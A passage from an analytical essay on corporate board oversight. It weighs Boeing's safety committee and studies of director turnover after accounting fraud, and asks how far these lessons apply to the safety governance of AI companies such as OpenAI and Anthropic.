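The evidence that the committee made aircraft safer is much weaker. The door plug failure shows that serious manufacturing errors could still get past Boeing's checks, but directors can't be expected to catch such errors themselves. A fairer test is whether the committee knew about quality problems in the factories and pressed for slower production, but there is no public record of those discussions. The panel's findings don't settle the question either, because the experts interviewed only one director and judged the board's attention to safety largely from what the board had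 told shareholders.

The panel learned a great deal by speaking to employees at every level, which a committee that hears mainly from senior executives would struggle to do. However, some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

The clearest refusal came from outside the company, when the FAA grounded similar aircraft and barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production after the door plug came off. Boeing's board could have slowed production itself, but there is no public evidence that its safety committee had asked it to.

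### Companies that rebuilt their boards after fraud

In his 2005 paper *Restoring Trust after Fraud*, the accounting professor David Farber studied 87 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of manipulating their accounts. In the year before the regulator detected the fraud, these companies had fewer outside directors, fewer financial experts on their audit committees and fewer audit committee meetings than a control group of companies it had not accused. Their chief executives were also more likely to chair the board.

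Three years after detection, the fraud companies had about the same share of outside directors as the control group, and their audit committees met more often. But financial analysts and large investors did not return in greater numbers, which Farber took as a sign that the companies still lacked credibility. Companies that improved their governance had better stock returns, even after he accounted for their earnings.

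This is modest evidence that rebuilding a board helps. Farber could not assign new directors at random, so companies with good prospects may have found it easier to recruit them. He also measured what investors thought of the companies, not whether the new directors ever refused an executive's request.

Farber's measures would have missed the main doubts about the AI companies' boards. In November 2023, three of OpenAI's six directors were independent of management. By March 2024, after the board had reinstated Sam Altman as a director, six of seven were. This was a great improvement on Farber's measure, although Altman had suggested two of the new directors. Boeing's directors were almost all outsiders even before the crashes, so appointing more outsiders would not have solved its problem.

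A 2006 study by Dalia Marciukaityte and colleagues, *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, reached a broadly similar result. Accused companies added outside directors to their boards and main committees, and later performed about as well as companies that had not been accused.

### What happens to directors who fail

Suraj Srinivasan examined the directors who had been in charge when the accounts were wrong. His 2005 paper, *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, covers 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Companies that had overstated their earnings lost far more directors within three years than the others did:

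| Group of companies | Directors who left within three years |
|---|---|
| Had overstated their earnings | 48% |
| Had similar financial performance (comparison group) | 33% |
| Had understated their earnings | 28% |
| Restated for technical reasons | 18% |

Directors also leave companies that are doing badly, so the comparison group suggests that the overstatement accounts for about 15 percentage points of the 48% departure rate. Directors were more likely to leave after serious errors, especially if they sat on the audit committee, which was responsible for checking the accounts. Directors of companies that had overstated earnings also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards, but few faced penalties from courts or regulators.

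Later studies disagree on whether directors lose seats at the sued company or only on other boards. In a 2007 paper, *Financial Fraud, Director Reputation, and Shareholder Wealth*, Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found no unusual director turnover at companies facing shareholder lawsuits over fraud, but the directors did lose seats elsewhere. *Accountability of Independent Directors*, published by François Brochet and Srinivasan in 2014, covers lawsuits from 1996 to 2010. Shareholders named only about 11% of the independent directors as defendants, and those directors received more votes against them and were more likely to leave. An average for the whole board can hide this effect because most of its members were never named.

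In all these studies, directors suffered for supervising too little. At OpenAI in 2023, however, three directors lost their seats days after dismissing the chief executive. High director turnover can therefore mean opposite things, so the figures are useful only alongside an account of what the directors did.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Accounting failures usually come to light. A company publishes a correction with a date and an amount, so researchers can tell which boards missed something. If an AI safety committee approves a dangerous model and nothing happens, outsiders may never learn that it made a mistake. If the committee delays a model, outsiders can't observe any harm the delay prevented. Aviation is in between. Crashes are public and independent investigators explain them, but careless work can go on for many years without causing a crash.

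Shareholders could also vote out the directors in these studies. The OpenAI Foundation's board elects its own members, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in the company. These directors therefore have less to fear from investors, whether they slow a product down or do nothing. Concern for their reputations might still push them to act, because many of them have careers and other board seats to protect.

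Every company in the studies was publicly listed, with audited accounts that a regulator could check against detailed rules. No comparable rules exist for judging whether an AI model is safe enough to release.

The duty to monitor has the same weakness. The directors of OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic owe it too, but courts have mostly enforced it when a company broke the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge stressed that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law or that the directors acted in bad faith. An AI company's directors could probably use the same defence for a risk that no statute covers.

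Boeing's settlement also depended on losses to the company itself, which had to compensate airlines and pay large penalties. An AI company might profit from a product that harms outsiders, and its shareholders would then have little reason to sue. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so a suit there would depend mainly on an attorney general.
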